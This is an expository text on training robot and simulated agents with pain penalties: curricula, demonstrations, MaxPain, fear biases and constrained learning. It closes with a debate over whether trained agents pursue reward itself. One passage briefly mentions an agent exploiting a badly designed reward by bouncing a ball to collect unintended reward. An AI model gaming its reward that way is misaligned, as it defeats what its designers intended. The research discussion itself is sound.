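Li and Shi's results show why it helps to count useful actions. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, their penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The penalized agents solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so their success rate alone couldn't show whether they had become passive. But they took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with 4 for agents without the penalty, so inaction doesn't explain the fall in harm.

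### Curiosity about pain

Curiosity about the penalty is useful when nobody can show the agent what to do or reward its progress. It also lets the designer balance learning speed against safety. Moving the midpoint of $b$ to a higher penalty makes the task easier to learn but causes harder impacts on average.

*ContactExplorer* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) questions whether curiosity should be based on force. It argues that contact forces in a many-fingered hand change too abruptly to predict reliably, and that the signal Huang and colleagues used is too coarse because it covers the whole hand. The method instead divides the object's surface into regions and counts how often each finger has touched each region. The bonus for a contact is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of earlier contacts of that kind in similar situations, so the fourth contact counts half as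 much as the first. The agent receives this bonus only when it beats its best score so far in the episode, so it gains nothing by tapping the same place repeatedly.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with five seeds each. It learned faster and succeeded more often than four alternatives, one of which rewarded errors in predicting contact force. The four didn't include Huang and colleagues' method, and the reward had no pain penalty. The results therefore support counting contacts as a way to explore, but they don't show that counting can overcome an aversion to contact. *Touch-based Curiosity for Sparse-Reward Tasks* (2021) describes another bonus, which rewards errors in predicting touch from an image. Without a penalty, this bonus doesn't favour gentle unexpected contacts over violent ones.

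If the agent pursues the curiosity bonus for its own sake, the bonus and the number of contacts stay high, but successes don't increase. Huang and colleagues saw something like this on the physical hand, where the agent that was curious about movement kept exploring and struggled to learn the task. If the bonus runs out too early, contacts rise and then fall back to zero before the first success.

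### Penalties that grow during training

A designer can also let the agent learn the task first and introduce the pain later. Suppose the penalty in the pressing task has a weight $w$ that rises from 0 to 1. The abrupt press earns $1-4.99w$, which is better than doing nothing until $w$ reaches 0.2. Below that weight the agent keeps pressing, and it earns more if it presses in two steps. The two-step press is worthwhile until $w$ reaches 0.27, and the four-step press remains worthwhile at full weight. The agent therefore has to learn a slower press before the one it uses stops being worthwhile. If the weight jumped from 0 to 1, an agent that had learned only the abrupt press would lose 3.99 each time and might stop pressing.

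Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, nevertheless got good results from introducing the penalty in a single jump. They penalised large motor commands in standard control tasks. Agents that faced the full penalty from the start sometimes learned only to keep their commands small. With the curriculum, agents learned the task first, and the penalty began once the critic's value estimates for the actor's choices had stayed high for long enough. The curriculum helped most when the penalty had a high weight and conflicted with the task. The penalty never exceeded 1 per step before weighting, so the jump was milder than it would be in the pressing task.

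Resetting the networks at the end of the first stage removed most of that stage's benefit, while discarding the stored experience made little difference. So the agent benefits from already having a policy that works.

Shukla and colleagues instead raised their movement penalties gradually, twentyfold in all. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight itself, raising it while the agent exceeds a set limit on harm and lowering it while the agent stays below that limit. One argument for changing the weight during training is that the task brings in little reward early on, so with a fixed weight that suits a skilled agent, the penalties can outweigh a beginner's reward.

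If the penalty weight rises too fast, successes and contacts both drop soon after an increase and don't recover. If it rises too late or stays too low, successes remain high but impacts don't fall.

Sometimes the penalty isn't needed. Freitag and colleagues also trained a mobile robot that earned a reward of 100 for reaching its goal. They found that penalising collisions mainly hindered exploration and didn't lead to better policies, so they left the penalty out. A collision already ended the episode, and with it the robot's chance of earning the reward.

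### Denser task rewards

Huang and colleagues' agents earned nothing from the task until they succeeded, but penalties may prevent learning even when agents are rewarded for partial progress. In *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up soft tofu with a two-fingered gripper. The arm earned rewards for approaching the tofu, lifting it, moving it closer to the goal and reaching the goal. It succeeded in 90% of attempts, averaged over three seeds, but never succeeded when they added a penalty for stress inside the tofu.

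The gripper may learn to do nothing because the penalty for squeezing is at first larger than the reward for hovering. The approach reward is at most 0.3 per step, and the gripper can earn nearly all of it by hovering with its open fingers around the tofu. It has to squeeze the tofu before it can lift it, and a combined stress of 8,500 pascals brings a penalty of about 0.6 per step.

The penalty affected pushing the tofu less, with success falling from 83% to 72%, but it didn't make pushing any gentler. Pushing caused only about a third as much average stress as lifting, and because the penalty depends on the square of the stress, the penalty for pushing was roughly a tenth as large.

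A dense reward therefore has to continue through the painful part of the task, with enough extra reward at each stage to offset the pain. Otherwise, the approach reward rises to a plateau while contacts and successes stay near zero. Raising the reward for success makes even a clumsy success worthwhile without reducing what the agent gains by becoming gentler, but it doesn't help an agent that never succeeds.

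### Demonstrations

Ikemura and colleagues overcame the failure with 20 demonstrations per task, which a person recorded by steering the simulated arm with a keyboard. Half of each training batch came from these demonstrations and half from the agent's own attempts, so the agent kept training on examples in which contact led to success, even if it avoided contact in its own attempts.

| Training for picking up tofu | Success | Highest stress (pascals) |
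|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 90% | 32,900 |
| Task reward and stress penalty | 0% | – |
| Task reward and demonstrations | 95% | 23,900 |
| Task reward, stress penalty and demonstrations | 97% | 17,800 |
| Imitation of the demonstrations alone | 44% | 13,400 |

The stress figures include only successful attempts. The demonstrations restored success and the penalty made the grip gentler, so the agent needed both. A curriculum also worked, in which the agent learned with a rigid object before training with the soft tofu and the stress penalty. It then succeeded in 90% of attempts, with a highest stress of 22,600 pascals. The curriculum changed the object and the penalty together, so it doesn't show which change mattered more.

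The result also held for a physical robot that picked up wet foam. Each policy made ten attempts and picked up the foam every time. The policy trained with only the task reward squeezed out 42% of the water, while the policy trained with the penalty and demonstrations squeezed out 10%.

People aren't always gentle enough to give good demonstrations. In *What is the Better Curriculum* (2026), a reflex controller with touch sensors adjusted the grip 25 times a second while a person steered the arm to collect fragile cups. A policy with no sense of touch then learned to grasp gently from recordings of these demonstrations. But it still needed the controller to cope with disturbances, so a good grasp in calm conditions doesn't prove that the policy can adjust its force.

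When the agent learns the task but not gentleness from demonstrations, success is high from early on and impacts barely decrease. It is also a bad sign if success starts high and declines while contacts become rarer. The agent is then learning faster from its own painful attempts than from the demonstrations.

### A ball that stings

Suppose a catch is worth 1, and the agent pays Huang and colleagues' penalty when a ball hits its hand. The ball weighs 50 grams and flies horizontally at 5 metres per second. If the hand stops it with a constant force, the force depends on how far the hand moves back with the ball:

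| Time to stop the ball (s) | Hand moves back (m) | Force (N) | Catch minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 5 | −3.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | −0.83 |
| 0.15 | 0.38 | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.77 |

The force here rises once and then stays constant, so the penalty is lower than for a press that reaches the same force in stages and then continues to 5 newtons. A catch is worthwhile only if the hand moves back by about a third of a metre. A beginner that holds its hand still will find every catch painful and learn to keep its hand away.

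Curiosity about pain wouldn't help much with this ball. The agent can choose how lightly its finger touches a block, but it can't choose how fast a ball arrives, and at a penalty of 4.99 the factor $b$ reduces the bonus to almost nothing. The agent also needs some slow balls. At 1 metre per second, a hand that stops the ball in one step feels 1 newton and still earns 0.88 for the catch, but at 2 metres per second the same catch earns nothing overall. The designer can therefore start with balls slower than 2 metres per second and increase their speed as the agent learns to move its hand back. Unlike raising the penalty's weight, this keeps what the critic has learned about slow balls correct.

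A reward for closeness carries the same risk as the approach reward for the tofu. Under the fingertip reward from *Catch It All!*, a hand can earn 0.37 per step without ever being stung by following the ball with its farthest fingertip 10 centimetres from the surface. The designer could add a reward for slowing the ball while it touches the hand, which the agent could earn only through contact. The designer could also use demonstrations from a policy that learned to catch before the sting was added. These would show the agent where to put its hand, and the penalty would then favour catches in which the hand gives way.

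To find the cause of a failure, the designer should plot contacts, catches and impacts separately for each ball speed. If contacts with fast balls disappear while slow catches continue, the agent may be right to avoid the fast ones. An arm that can move back only 25 centimetres loses at least 0.83 on every 5-metre-per-second ball it catches with a constant force. The designer can check by scripting the gentlest catch the arm can make and scoring it with the same reward. If the score is below zero, avoiding those balls is the best policy under that reward, so the designer needs to change the reward rather than the training. If the score is above zero, the agent is stuck in a local optimum and needs one of the remedies.

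## Separate learning systems and fixed limits for harm

All of these remedies keep pain as one term in the total reward. A catch worth 10 that causes pain of 9 gives the agent a total of 1, the same as a painless catch worth 1.

If 9 is the right penalty for that pain, the agent needs only the sum, because it should value the two catches equally. But designers rarely know the right penalty in advance, and it can change. If wear makes the same knock twice as harmful, the first catch is worth −8 and the second is still worth 1. An agent that has stored only the value 1 for each catch can't tell which value to revise until it has been knocked again.

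A designer can instead train a second learner to predict pain, build in a bias towards withdrawal, or set a limit on harm.

### A penalty that slowed learning

In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) tested whether subtracting a penalty helps at all. They simulated one arm of the small humanoid robot NAO, which had to bring its hand within 10 millimetres of a target by moving its shoulder and elbow. Bending a joint close to its mechanical limit counted as harmful. The harm signal was zero over the middle 80% of a joint's range and strongest at either limit.

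Every agent received a reward for reaching the target. Some also received a penalty based on the harm signal, some received the signal as an extra input, and some had both. An evolutionary search tuned the learning settings for each kind of agent and produced a reward of 10 and a penalty of at most 0.1 per step.

| Agent | Error summed over training (m) | Final error (mm) | Harm signal summed over training |
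|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1.17 | 39 | 95 |
| Reward and penalty | 1.69 | 36 | 143 |
| Reward and harm input | 1.15 | 27 | 92 |
| Reward, penalty and harm input | 1.39 | 35 | 121 |

The penalty was meant to reduce harm, but it raised the harm signal by 50% and the summed error by 44%. The agents probably accumulated more harm because they took longer to learn the task. None of the final errors differed reliably from that of the reward-only agents.

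The harm input partly offset the penalty's negative effect. The network could in principle have computed this signal from the joint angles it already received, so the benefit resembles that of the ready-made image differences in Amiranashvili and colleagues' experiments. Without a penalty, the input did not reliably change the amount of harm, as expected when harm does not reduce the agents' reward.

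Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that the penalty slowed learning because one number can't represent both reward and punishment. In their example, a reward of 100 with a punishment of 90 looks the same as a reward of 10. But their settings make this confusion unlikely. The largest penalty only reduced the reward for a successful reach from 10 to 9.9, and no other event in the task gave a reward close to that.

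Their algorithm may be part of the reason. It moves the actor towards an action that was better than expected, but does not move it away from one that was worse. A painful movement therefore lowers the critic's estimate but does not directly become less likely. PPO does make such movements less likely, so the result may not apply to it.

In *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter then tried four shapes of penalty, including one that applied only at the limit and one that increased linearly. All four slowed learning, with summed errors between 1.35 and 1.99 metres. After training, the agents performed about as well as those trained with reward only.

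An earlier study had found the opposite, that a penalty at the joint limits sped up reaching. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues attributed this to luck, because that study used one start-target pair at a time and did not search systematically for good settings. The earlier agents also earned reward for getting closer to the target, whereas the later agents earned none until they reached it. A penalty may do less harm to learning when the agent has other guidance.

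### Learning the worst that could happen

Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, gave pain a learner of its own. Their algorithm, MaxPain, divides the feedback $r$ at each step into a reward $\max(r,0)$ and a pain $p=-\min(r,0)$, so that both are positive amounts. One learner estimates future reward with the usual update for action values. The other estimates future pain:

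$$Q_p(s_t,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_p(s_t,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(p_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_p(s_{t+1},a')\bigr)$$

This looks like the reward learner's update, but the maximum now selects the most painful next action. $Q_p$ is therefore the pain the agent would suffer if it took action $a$ and then did the worst thing available at every later step. The agent never intends to follow that policy. It uses the estimate as a warning, and favours actions with a high value of

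$$w\,Q_r(s,a) - (1-w)\,Q_p(s,a)$$

where $Q_r$ is the estimate of future reward and $w$ sets the balance between the two.

The division works only if the feedback has not already combined the pain with a reward. If a catch worth 10 and a pain of 9 arrive as a total of 1, the formula gives a reward of 1 and a pain of 0, the same result as for a painless catch worth 1. To distinguish the two catches, a designer has to make the simulator send reward and pain as separate signals.

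MaxPain behaves differently from a single learner because its two learners assume different future actions. If both estimated the consequences of the same policy with the same discount rate, expected reward minus expected pain would equal the value a single learner estimates from the combined signal, so having two learners would not change behaviour.

Suppose an agent can reach food worth 10 by a five-step path along a ledge or a seven-step path one cell further from the edge. Falling brings pain of 10 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward estimate is 6.56 for stepping onto the ledge and 5.31 for starting the detour. An ordinary learner that makes no allowance for slips chooses the ledge, because the best next action there is to keep walking safely. The pain learner calculates pain as if the agent will step off the ledge at the first opportunity. It gives the ledge a pain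 of 9 and the detour a pain of 8.1, because an agent on the detour would have to step onto the ledge before it could fall.

With equal weights, the ledge still scores slightly higher than the detour, at −2.44 against −2.79 before halving. But the two learners can use different discount rates. If the pain learner's rate is 0.5, its estimates of pain fall to 5 for the ledge and 2.5 for the detour, and the detour scores higher, at 2.81 against 1.56. A shorter horizon helps the pain learner distinguish between levels of danger here, because with a long one everywhere near the edge looks almost equally dangerous.

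MaxPain's pain estimate also persists after the agent learns to dodge reliably, because dodging does not change what would have happened if the agent had stayed. In an ordinary critic, the negative value of a warning light fades at that point.

Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and on a delayed version of the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They report substantially better early exploration and much safer behaviour. Both are small benchmark problems, so the results show that the idea can work, but not how well it would protect a robot.

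### Deep MaxPain and its difficulties

Later versions replaced the value tables with neural networks. In *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, Wang and Uchibe (2024) examined why the worst-case update helps. They used a nine-by-nine maze in which the agent lost 0.1 each time it bumped into a wall and earned no reward, even at the goal.

An ordinary learner assigned a value of 0 to every cell, since the best policy never bumps into anything. The worst-case learner assigned −1 to cells beside a wall, −0.9 to those one step away and −0.81 to those two steps away. With a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that bumps into a wall forever loses $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$, and each step of distance multiplies this by 0.9. The values map how far each cell is from danger, so an agent can use them to keep a safe distance.

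The map also has a drawback. In a single run of ordinary trial-and-error learning, the agent with the worst-case learner soon reached the goal, but later found two safe cells and stayed there for long periods. This was a sensible way to avoid the walls, since the agent had no reward to pursue. The pain learner needs a reward learner strong enough to make the agent leave its safe cells.

Deep MaxPain turns each learner's values into a policy and takes a weighted average of the two policies' action probabilities. If the reward policy reaches for an object with probability 0.9 and the pain-avoiding policy with probability 0.02, an agent that weights them equally reaches with probability 0.46. In the original MaxPain, a large enough pain estimate can make an action very unlikely, but in this example the probability of reaching can't fall below 0.45, half the reward policy's 0.9, however severe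 the pain.

In their robot simulations, Wang and Uchibe instead compared the total reward and total pain that the two learners predicted for the current state, and gave control to the policy with the larger prediction. This lets the pain learner take over completely near danger, but it can also make the agent ignore pain entirely when the predicted reward is only slightly larger than the predicted pain.

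Wang and Uchibe also softened the worst-case assumption. For $n$ possible actions, their update in effect replaces the maximum of the pain estimates with

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a} e^{\eta\,Q_p(s,a)}\Bigr)$$

If one of two actions is painless and the other leads to pain of 1, this gives 0.93 when $\eta = 10$ and 0.62 when $\eta = 1$. The value approaches the plain average of 0.5 as $\eta$ approaches 0. A designer can therefore make the learner more pessimistic by increasing $\eta$.

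A harder problem is where the pain learner gets its data. It needs to know what the most painful actions lead to, but the agent avoids those actions. Wang and Uchibe keep separate stores of experience for the two learners. Each new experience goes to the pain store with probability

$$\frac{\pi_-(a|s)}{\pi_-(a|s)+\pi_+(a|s)}$$

where $\pi_-$ is the policy that would seek pain and $\pi_+$ the one that seeks reward. If the first would take an action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.2, the experience goes to the pain store three times in four. Sorting gives the pain learner a larger share of relevant examples, but it can't supply experience of actions the agent never takes.

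In tests, the system controlled a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes, with a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.5 for each collision. It reportedly performed better with separate stores than with a single one. Each method ran five times per maze, and the ranking of the methods was sensitive to the settings.

Another weakness of the comparison with ordinary deep learners is that they used a discount rate of 0.9, while the reward learners in the MaxPain systems used 0.99. From 50 steps away, a goal worth 5 has a discounted value of about 0.03 at a rate of 0.9 and 3.0 at a rate of 0.99. Some of MaxPain's advantage may come from giving more weight to distant goals.

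### An inborn push to withdraw

MaxPain learns how much pain each action could lead to. An animal often needs to learn less than that, because pulling back is a good response to many dangers and the animal can do it without learning. Psychologists call a response Pavlovian when a learned prediction triggers it automatically, and instrumental when the animal performs it for its consequences.

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, combined the two kinds of control. Their agent learns ordinary action values $Q(s,a)$ from reward and pain together. It also learns $V_p(s)$, the total future pain expected from a state. This second prediction pushes the agent towards withdrawal whatever the action values say. The strength of an action is

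$$\rho(s,a) = \begin{cases} (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) + \omega\,V_p(s) & \text{if } a \text{ is a withdrawal} \\ (1-\omega)\,Q(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the influence of fear. The agent chooses at random, but much more often among strong actions than weak ones.

Suppose approaching an object is worth 0.6, withdrawing is worth 0.2 and the expected pain is 0.5.

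| Influence of fear, $\omega$ | Strength of approach | Strength of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

Withdrawal becomes the stronger action once $\omega$ exceeds 0.44. The value of 0.6 already includes any pain from approaching, so the fear term counts that pain twice. This double counting is useful while the action values are unreliable, but once they are accurate, it makes the agent turn down things that are worth the pain.

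### When fear costs too much

Mahajan and colleagues tested the agent in grid worlds. In the main one, it started in one corner and had to reach a goal in the opposite corner, which gave a reward of 1, past cells that each gave a penalty of 0.1. One move in ten slipped sideways. They trained each agent for 1,000 episodes, measured total pain and total steps, and averaged the results over ten runs.

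With $\omega$ fixed at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, the agent had the least pain at 0.5, but it needed more steps than at 0.1. At 0.9 it did badly on both pain and steps. It lost track of the goal, and because an episode ended only at the goal, it kept wandering and getting hurt. In another world, which had three routes to the goal, more fear (a higher $\omega$) reduced pain until $\omega$ reached 0.7, after which it could increase pain.

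A T-shaped maze shows the lost reward more directly. The left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, but reaching the larger reward involved at least 0.5 in pain. After discounting, the right arm was only slightly better, and an agent without the fear bias chose the two arms about equally often. As the fixed bias increased, the agent went left more often and experienced the large reward less. The value of the right arm then spread back less well through the maze, which gave the agent even less reason to go there.

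To avoid these losses, Mahajan and colleagues let uncertainty set the influence of fear. The agent keeps a running average $\Omega$ of the size of its prediction errors $\delta$:

$$\Omega \leftarrow (1-k)\,\Omega + k\,|\delta|, \qquad \omega = \min(\kappa\,\Omega,\ 1)$$

In the main grid world, $k$ was 0.06 and $\kappa$ was 6.5. With these settings, $\omega$ settles at 0.65 if the errors average 0.1, and at 0.13 if learning reduces them to 0.02. The agent is therefore cautious while its errors are large and relies more on its action values as those values improve. $\omega$ actually ended at 0.42 because the random slips kept causing errors that learning could not remove.

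This agent suffered almost as little pain as the one with a fixed setting of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. But the comparison favoured it, because Mahajan and colleagues searched for the best values of its two settings in each world and tried only a few fixed values of $\omega$. They therefore claim only that some settings improve the trade-off. They also trained an agent beforehand in the same world, with pain and no reward, to establish which moves count as withdrawal. They regard this training as a stand-in for evolution, but it gives the fearful agents information about the layout that the plain learner lacks.

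The rule is also not cautious at first. In the simulations, $\Omega$ started at 0, so the agent had no fear bias until it had made some errors. With errors of 0.1, $\omega$ reaches only about 0.30 after ten updates. A designer who wants protection from the first step could start $\Omega$ higher. The rule also ignores the sign of the errors, so an unexpectedly large reward increases the influence of fear.

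### Touching jellyfish in virtual reality

Mahajan and colleagues then looked for the same flexible bias in people. In a virtual sea, 28 volunteers met jellyfish of four colours and had to touch each one or pull their hand back. With one colour, withdrawing led to an electric shock 80% of the time and touching led to one 20% of the time. With another colour, these odds were reversed. For the other two colours, the chance of a shock was 50% whatever the person did in the first half of the session, but in the second half one choice became safer for each of them too.

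Over 240 trials, the volunteers received an average of 89 shocks. Someone choosing at random would expect 120, and someone who always made the right choice would expect 66, so the volunteers achieved somewhat more than half of the possible reduction in shocks.

Direct measures of participants' choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant bias towards withdrawal. The evidence comes from fitting models to the data. A model in which the influence of fear varied with uncertainty predicted choices better than one with a fixed influence, and it also did better when the models had to predict reaction times as well. But the largest improvement came from a simpler change, adding a constant preference, which for most people favoured touching the jellyfish.

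Uncertainty only decreased during the session, so a bias that faded with practice for some other reason might explain the results just as well. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would include colours that became less predictable. They also accept that an ordinary learner with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly, so the results don't show that people need a separate fear system.

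They suggest that some anxiety and chronic pain could involve a fear bias that does not weaken when the world becomes predictable. If so, treatment should help patients recognise what they can control, rather than try to reduce fear in every situation. The experiment included only healthy people and did not test this.

### A limit instead of a price

Mahajan and colleagues describe the separate fear system as a soft way to keep losses within bounds. But nothing in their formula states what the bound is or counts how much harm the agent has suffered. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer states a limit directly. If $R(\pi)$ is the average total reward per episode under policy $\pi$, $C(\pi)$ the average number of harmful hits and $d$ the limit, the problem is

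$$\text{maximise } R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

The usual way to solve it is to give each hit a price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and to adjust the price during training. The policy learns to maximise

$$R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

while the price follows

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

where $\beta$ is a step size. The penalty weight that adjusts itself in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* is a multiplier of this kind. The policy still learns from a sum, but the designer specifies an amount of harm, which is often easier to judge than a price.

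Suppose the limit is 2 hits per episode, the agent currently takes 8, the penalty per hit is 0.8 and the step size is 0.05. The agent is 6 hits over the limit, so the penalty rises to $0.8 + 0.05 \times 6 = 1.1$.

To see what happens next, suppose the agent has only two routes. The short one earns 10 with 8 hits, and the safe one earns 1 with no hits. The short route is better while $10 - 8\lambda$ is greater than 1, which means while the price is below 1.125. If the agent always switches to the better route at once, training proceeds like this:

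| Update | Price | Route | Hits per episode | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | Short | 8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | Short | 8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | Safe | 0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | Safe | 0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | Safe | 0 | 1.1 |

After the fifth update, the penalty returns to 1.1 and the last four rows repeat. Over each cycle, the agent averages exactly 2 hits per episode, although no single episode has 2. A neural network policy would change more gradually, but its number of hits can still swing above and below the limit because the penalty changes only in response to past harm.

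The problem would remain even with perfect training. The best policy that meets this limit takes the short route at random in a quarter of episodes and earns 3.25 on average. In each of those episodes, the agent receives four times the permitted number of hits. If it must never exceed 2 hits in any episode, it has to take the safe route, which earns 1.

The harm during training can also be large. Suppose the penalty per hit starts at 0 and must reach 1.1, and each update changes it by 0.05 times the average number of hits per episode above the limit. These excesses must add up to 22 over the updates. If each update uses 100 episodes, the agent takes 2,200 hits above the limit by the time the penalty reaches 1.1. A larger step size raises the penalty after fewer hits but causes wider swings. Starting with a high penalty protects the agent early on but brings back the risk that it learns to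 avoid contact altogether.

Mahajan and colleagues found a trade-off between safety and efficient learning in their simulations, and they report that studies of constrained learning have found a similar one.

Keeping every episode within the limit requires a different mechanism. The designer can include the number of remaining hits in the agent's observations, so that the policy can become more careful as that number falls. A fixed rule outside the policy can then block any action that might cause a third hit. Like Ameloot's guarantee for A-learning, this works only if a safe action still exists and the agent can identify it from its sensor readings. The rule therefore has to intervene before the agent reaches a place where every action would cause a hit.

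### Matching the method to the harm

Subtracting pain from reward is still the simplest choice when the designer can say how much reward would make up for a given amount of pain. The heat in Animal-AI's hot zone can be handled this way, since crossing the zone for food can be worthwhile.

A worst-case learner such as MaxPain's suits tasks where a single mistake during otherwise good behaviour could cause harm, such as a fall from a ledge. It is poorly suited to tasks where the agent always has to work close to harm. A gripper holding tofu could crush it at the next step, so a worst-case learner predicts severe pain however gentle the grip is. Softening the update or giving pain a lower weight would reduce this problem but weaken warnings elsewhere.

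A fear bias is most useful when the agent meets unfamiliar things and one response is nearly always safe. For example, a hand touching unknown objects can usually pull back safely. The bias is less useful when a snake is falling from above, because no single response is always safe. It should also weaken as the agent's predictions improve, or the agent will keep giving up rewards it has learned to get safely.

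Limits on average harm suit damage that builds up towards a known tolerance, such as how many knocks a gripper can take before it needs servicing. The total over many episodes matters, and a bad episode can offset several good ones without breaking anything. The designer should still train in simulation first, because violations of the limit are needed to tune the penalty for harm.

A limit on average harm is unsuitable for harm that must never happen. A policy that breaks one hand per thousand episodes may meet such a limit and still be unacceptable. Such harm needs a rule that overrides the policy, like the gripper's reflex but triggered before contact, and tests that deliberately put the agent in situations where the rule has to act. The same agent can also receive a reward penalty for milder pain. For example, a catching robot might lose a little reward when a ball stings its palm, while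 a separate rule moves its hand out of the way of any brick.

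## What an agent trained on reward and pain comes to value

A robot that catches balls and avoids bricks behaves as if it liked balls and disliked bricks. This behaviour could have several explanations. The robot might seek reward and catch balls as a means to it. It might seek contact that doesn't hurt, or round shapes for their own sake. It might also have no goal at all, only a rule that turns images into movements. All four would produce the same behaviour on the training task, so to distinguish them, an experimenter has to create a situation in which they would produce different behaviour.

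### The cue-swap test

Suppose an agent is trained with PPO on falling circles and diamonds of equal width, and its camera is sharp enough to tell them apart. Catching a circle gives a reward of +1, while any contact with a diamond sets off the pain signal and gives −1. After training, the experimenter swaps their effects, so diamonds are harmless and earn +1, while circles hurt and give −1.

If learning is off and the agent doesn't observe its reward or pain, the swap can't show what the agent values. The agent has no evidence that the world has changed, so it will keep catching circles even if it seeks only reward.

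The experimenter can add reward and pain to the agent's observations and give it a recurrent network so that it can remember earlier trials. But if every shape had a fixed effect during training, the agent never needed this feedback and may ignore it. Training should therefore include squares and stars whose effects change from episode to episode, while circles stay good and diamonds stay painful. The agent then learns to judge squares and stars by recent results.

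| What the agent seeks | Learning off, no feedback | Learning off, with feedback | Learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Catches circles | Soon switches to diamonds | Soon switches to diamonds |
| Painless contact | Catches circles | Soon switches to diamonds | Soon switches to diamonds |
| Round shapes | Catches circles | Keeps catching circles | Gives up circles, tries diamonds much later |
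| Nothing (a fixed rule) | Catches circles | Keeps catching circles | Gives up circles, tries diamonds much later |

The last column assumes that agents seeking reward or painless contact still receive the feedback. With learning on, all four agents can end up catching diamonds, so the experimenter has to look at how their behavior changes along the way. For example, an agent might store action values and have a learning rate of 0.5. Its estimate for catching a circle falls from 1 to 0 after one painful catch and to −0.5 after two, so it soon stops catching circles. Its estimate for touching a diamond is −1 and changes only when it touches one. If it touches one diamond in 50 at random, it needs about 100 diamonds to raise the estimate to 0.5, and it avoids everything in the meantime.

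Two more changes can distinguish the remaining possibilities. If painless contact stops earning reward, an agent that seeks reward should stop pursuing such contact, while one that seeks contact itself should continue. If a wall blocks the usual path to a circle, an agent that seeks round shapes should find a way around it, while one that follows a fixed rule will probably run into it.

### Reward as the goal

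In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In one of their examples, an agent receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. This simple reward produces complex abilities because the world is complex. To collect as many pebbles as possible, the agent may have to recognise them, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. A squirrel that minimised hunger or pain would likewise need perception, memory and skilled movement.

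The history of game-playing programs gives this argument some support. Researchers once worked on openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems. AlphaZero learned all of them from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. The catching agent is a much smaller example, since nobody trained it separately to tell shapes apart or time its movements.

This claim is about abilities and leaves open what a trained agent wants. Silver and colleagues call their main hypothesis "agnostic to the nature of the agent", but they expect a powerful agent to adapt its behaviour to whatever brings reward as long as it keeps learning. They don't guarantee how quickly it will adapt. In the cue-swap test, such an agent should end up catching diamonds. The argument doesn't cover agents that have stopped learning, which are common in practice.

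*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes that a single number is enough. The catching agent illustrates a reason to doubt this, because a learner that receives only the sum of reward and pain can't learn to care about the pain separately.

### Reward as a chisel

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents usually don't pursue reward. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". When an agent gets a reward for picking up trash, training strengthens the computations that led it to recognise the trash, move towards it and put it away, and none of these computations has to represent the reward.

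PPO fits this description well, because the reward affects only how training changes the policy network. After a catch, training strengthens whatever led to it, such as detecting a round outline and moving underneath. On this view, the agent in the cue-swap test should keep catching circles until further training changes the network.

The same point applies to agents that exploit a badly designed reward. If MIMo learned to bounce the ball instead of holding it, it would collect more reward than its designers intended, but it would only have learned to bounce balls and would not need any notion of reward.

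Shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope developed in 2022, extends this account to values. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those where reward strengthened it. The catching agent might have one shard that pulls it towards nearby round things and another that pushes it away from pointed ones. A circle with one corner would activate both, and the agent's movement would depend on their relative strength.

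*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection to Turner's conclusion from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is most convincing for agents that plan. An agent that predicts the reward of each possible movement and chooses the one with the highest prediction is using reward as its criterion. If it learns that circles now bring −1, it can change its behaviour at once, without practising the new response. But it is still aiming at its own prediction of reward, which can be wrong.

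*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts Turner's conclusion in a narrower form. As its title suggests, researchers may optimise for reward even if their agents do not. They discard agents that score badly and keep those that score well, whatever the agents seek.

The disagreement partly reflects two uses of the word "reward". De Font Reaulx, asking what reward corresponds to in people, points out that it must be simple enough to come from an inborn signal that drives learning, and must also be something the person tries to achieve. In the catching agent, the number +1 clearly meets the first requirement. Whether it meets the second depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

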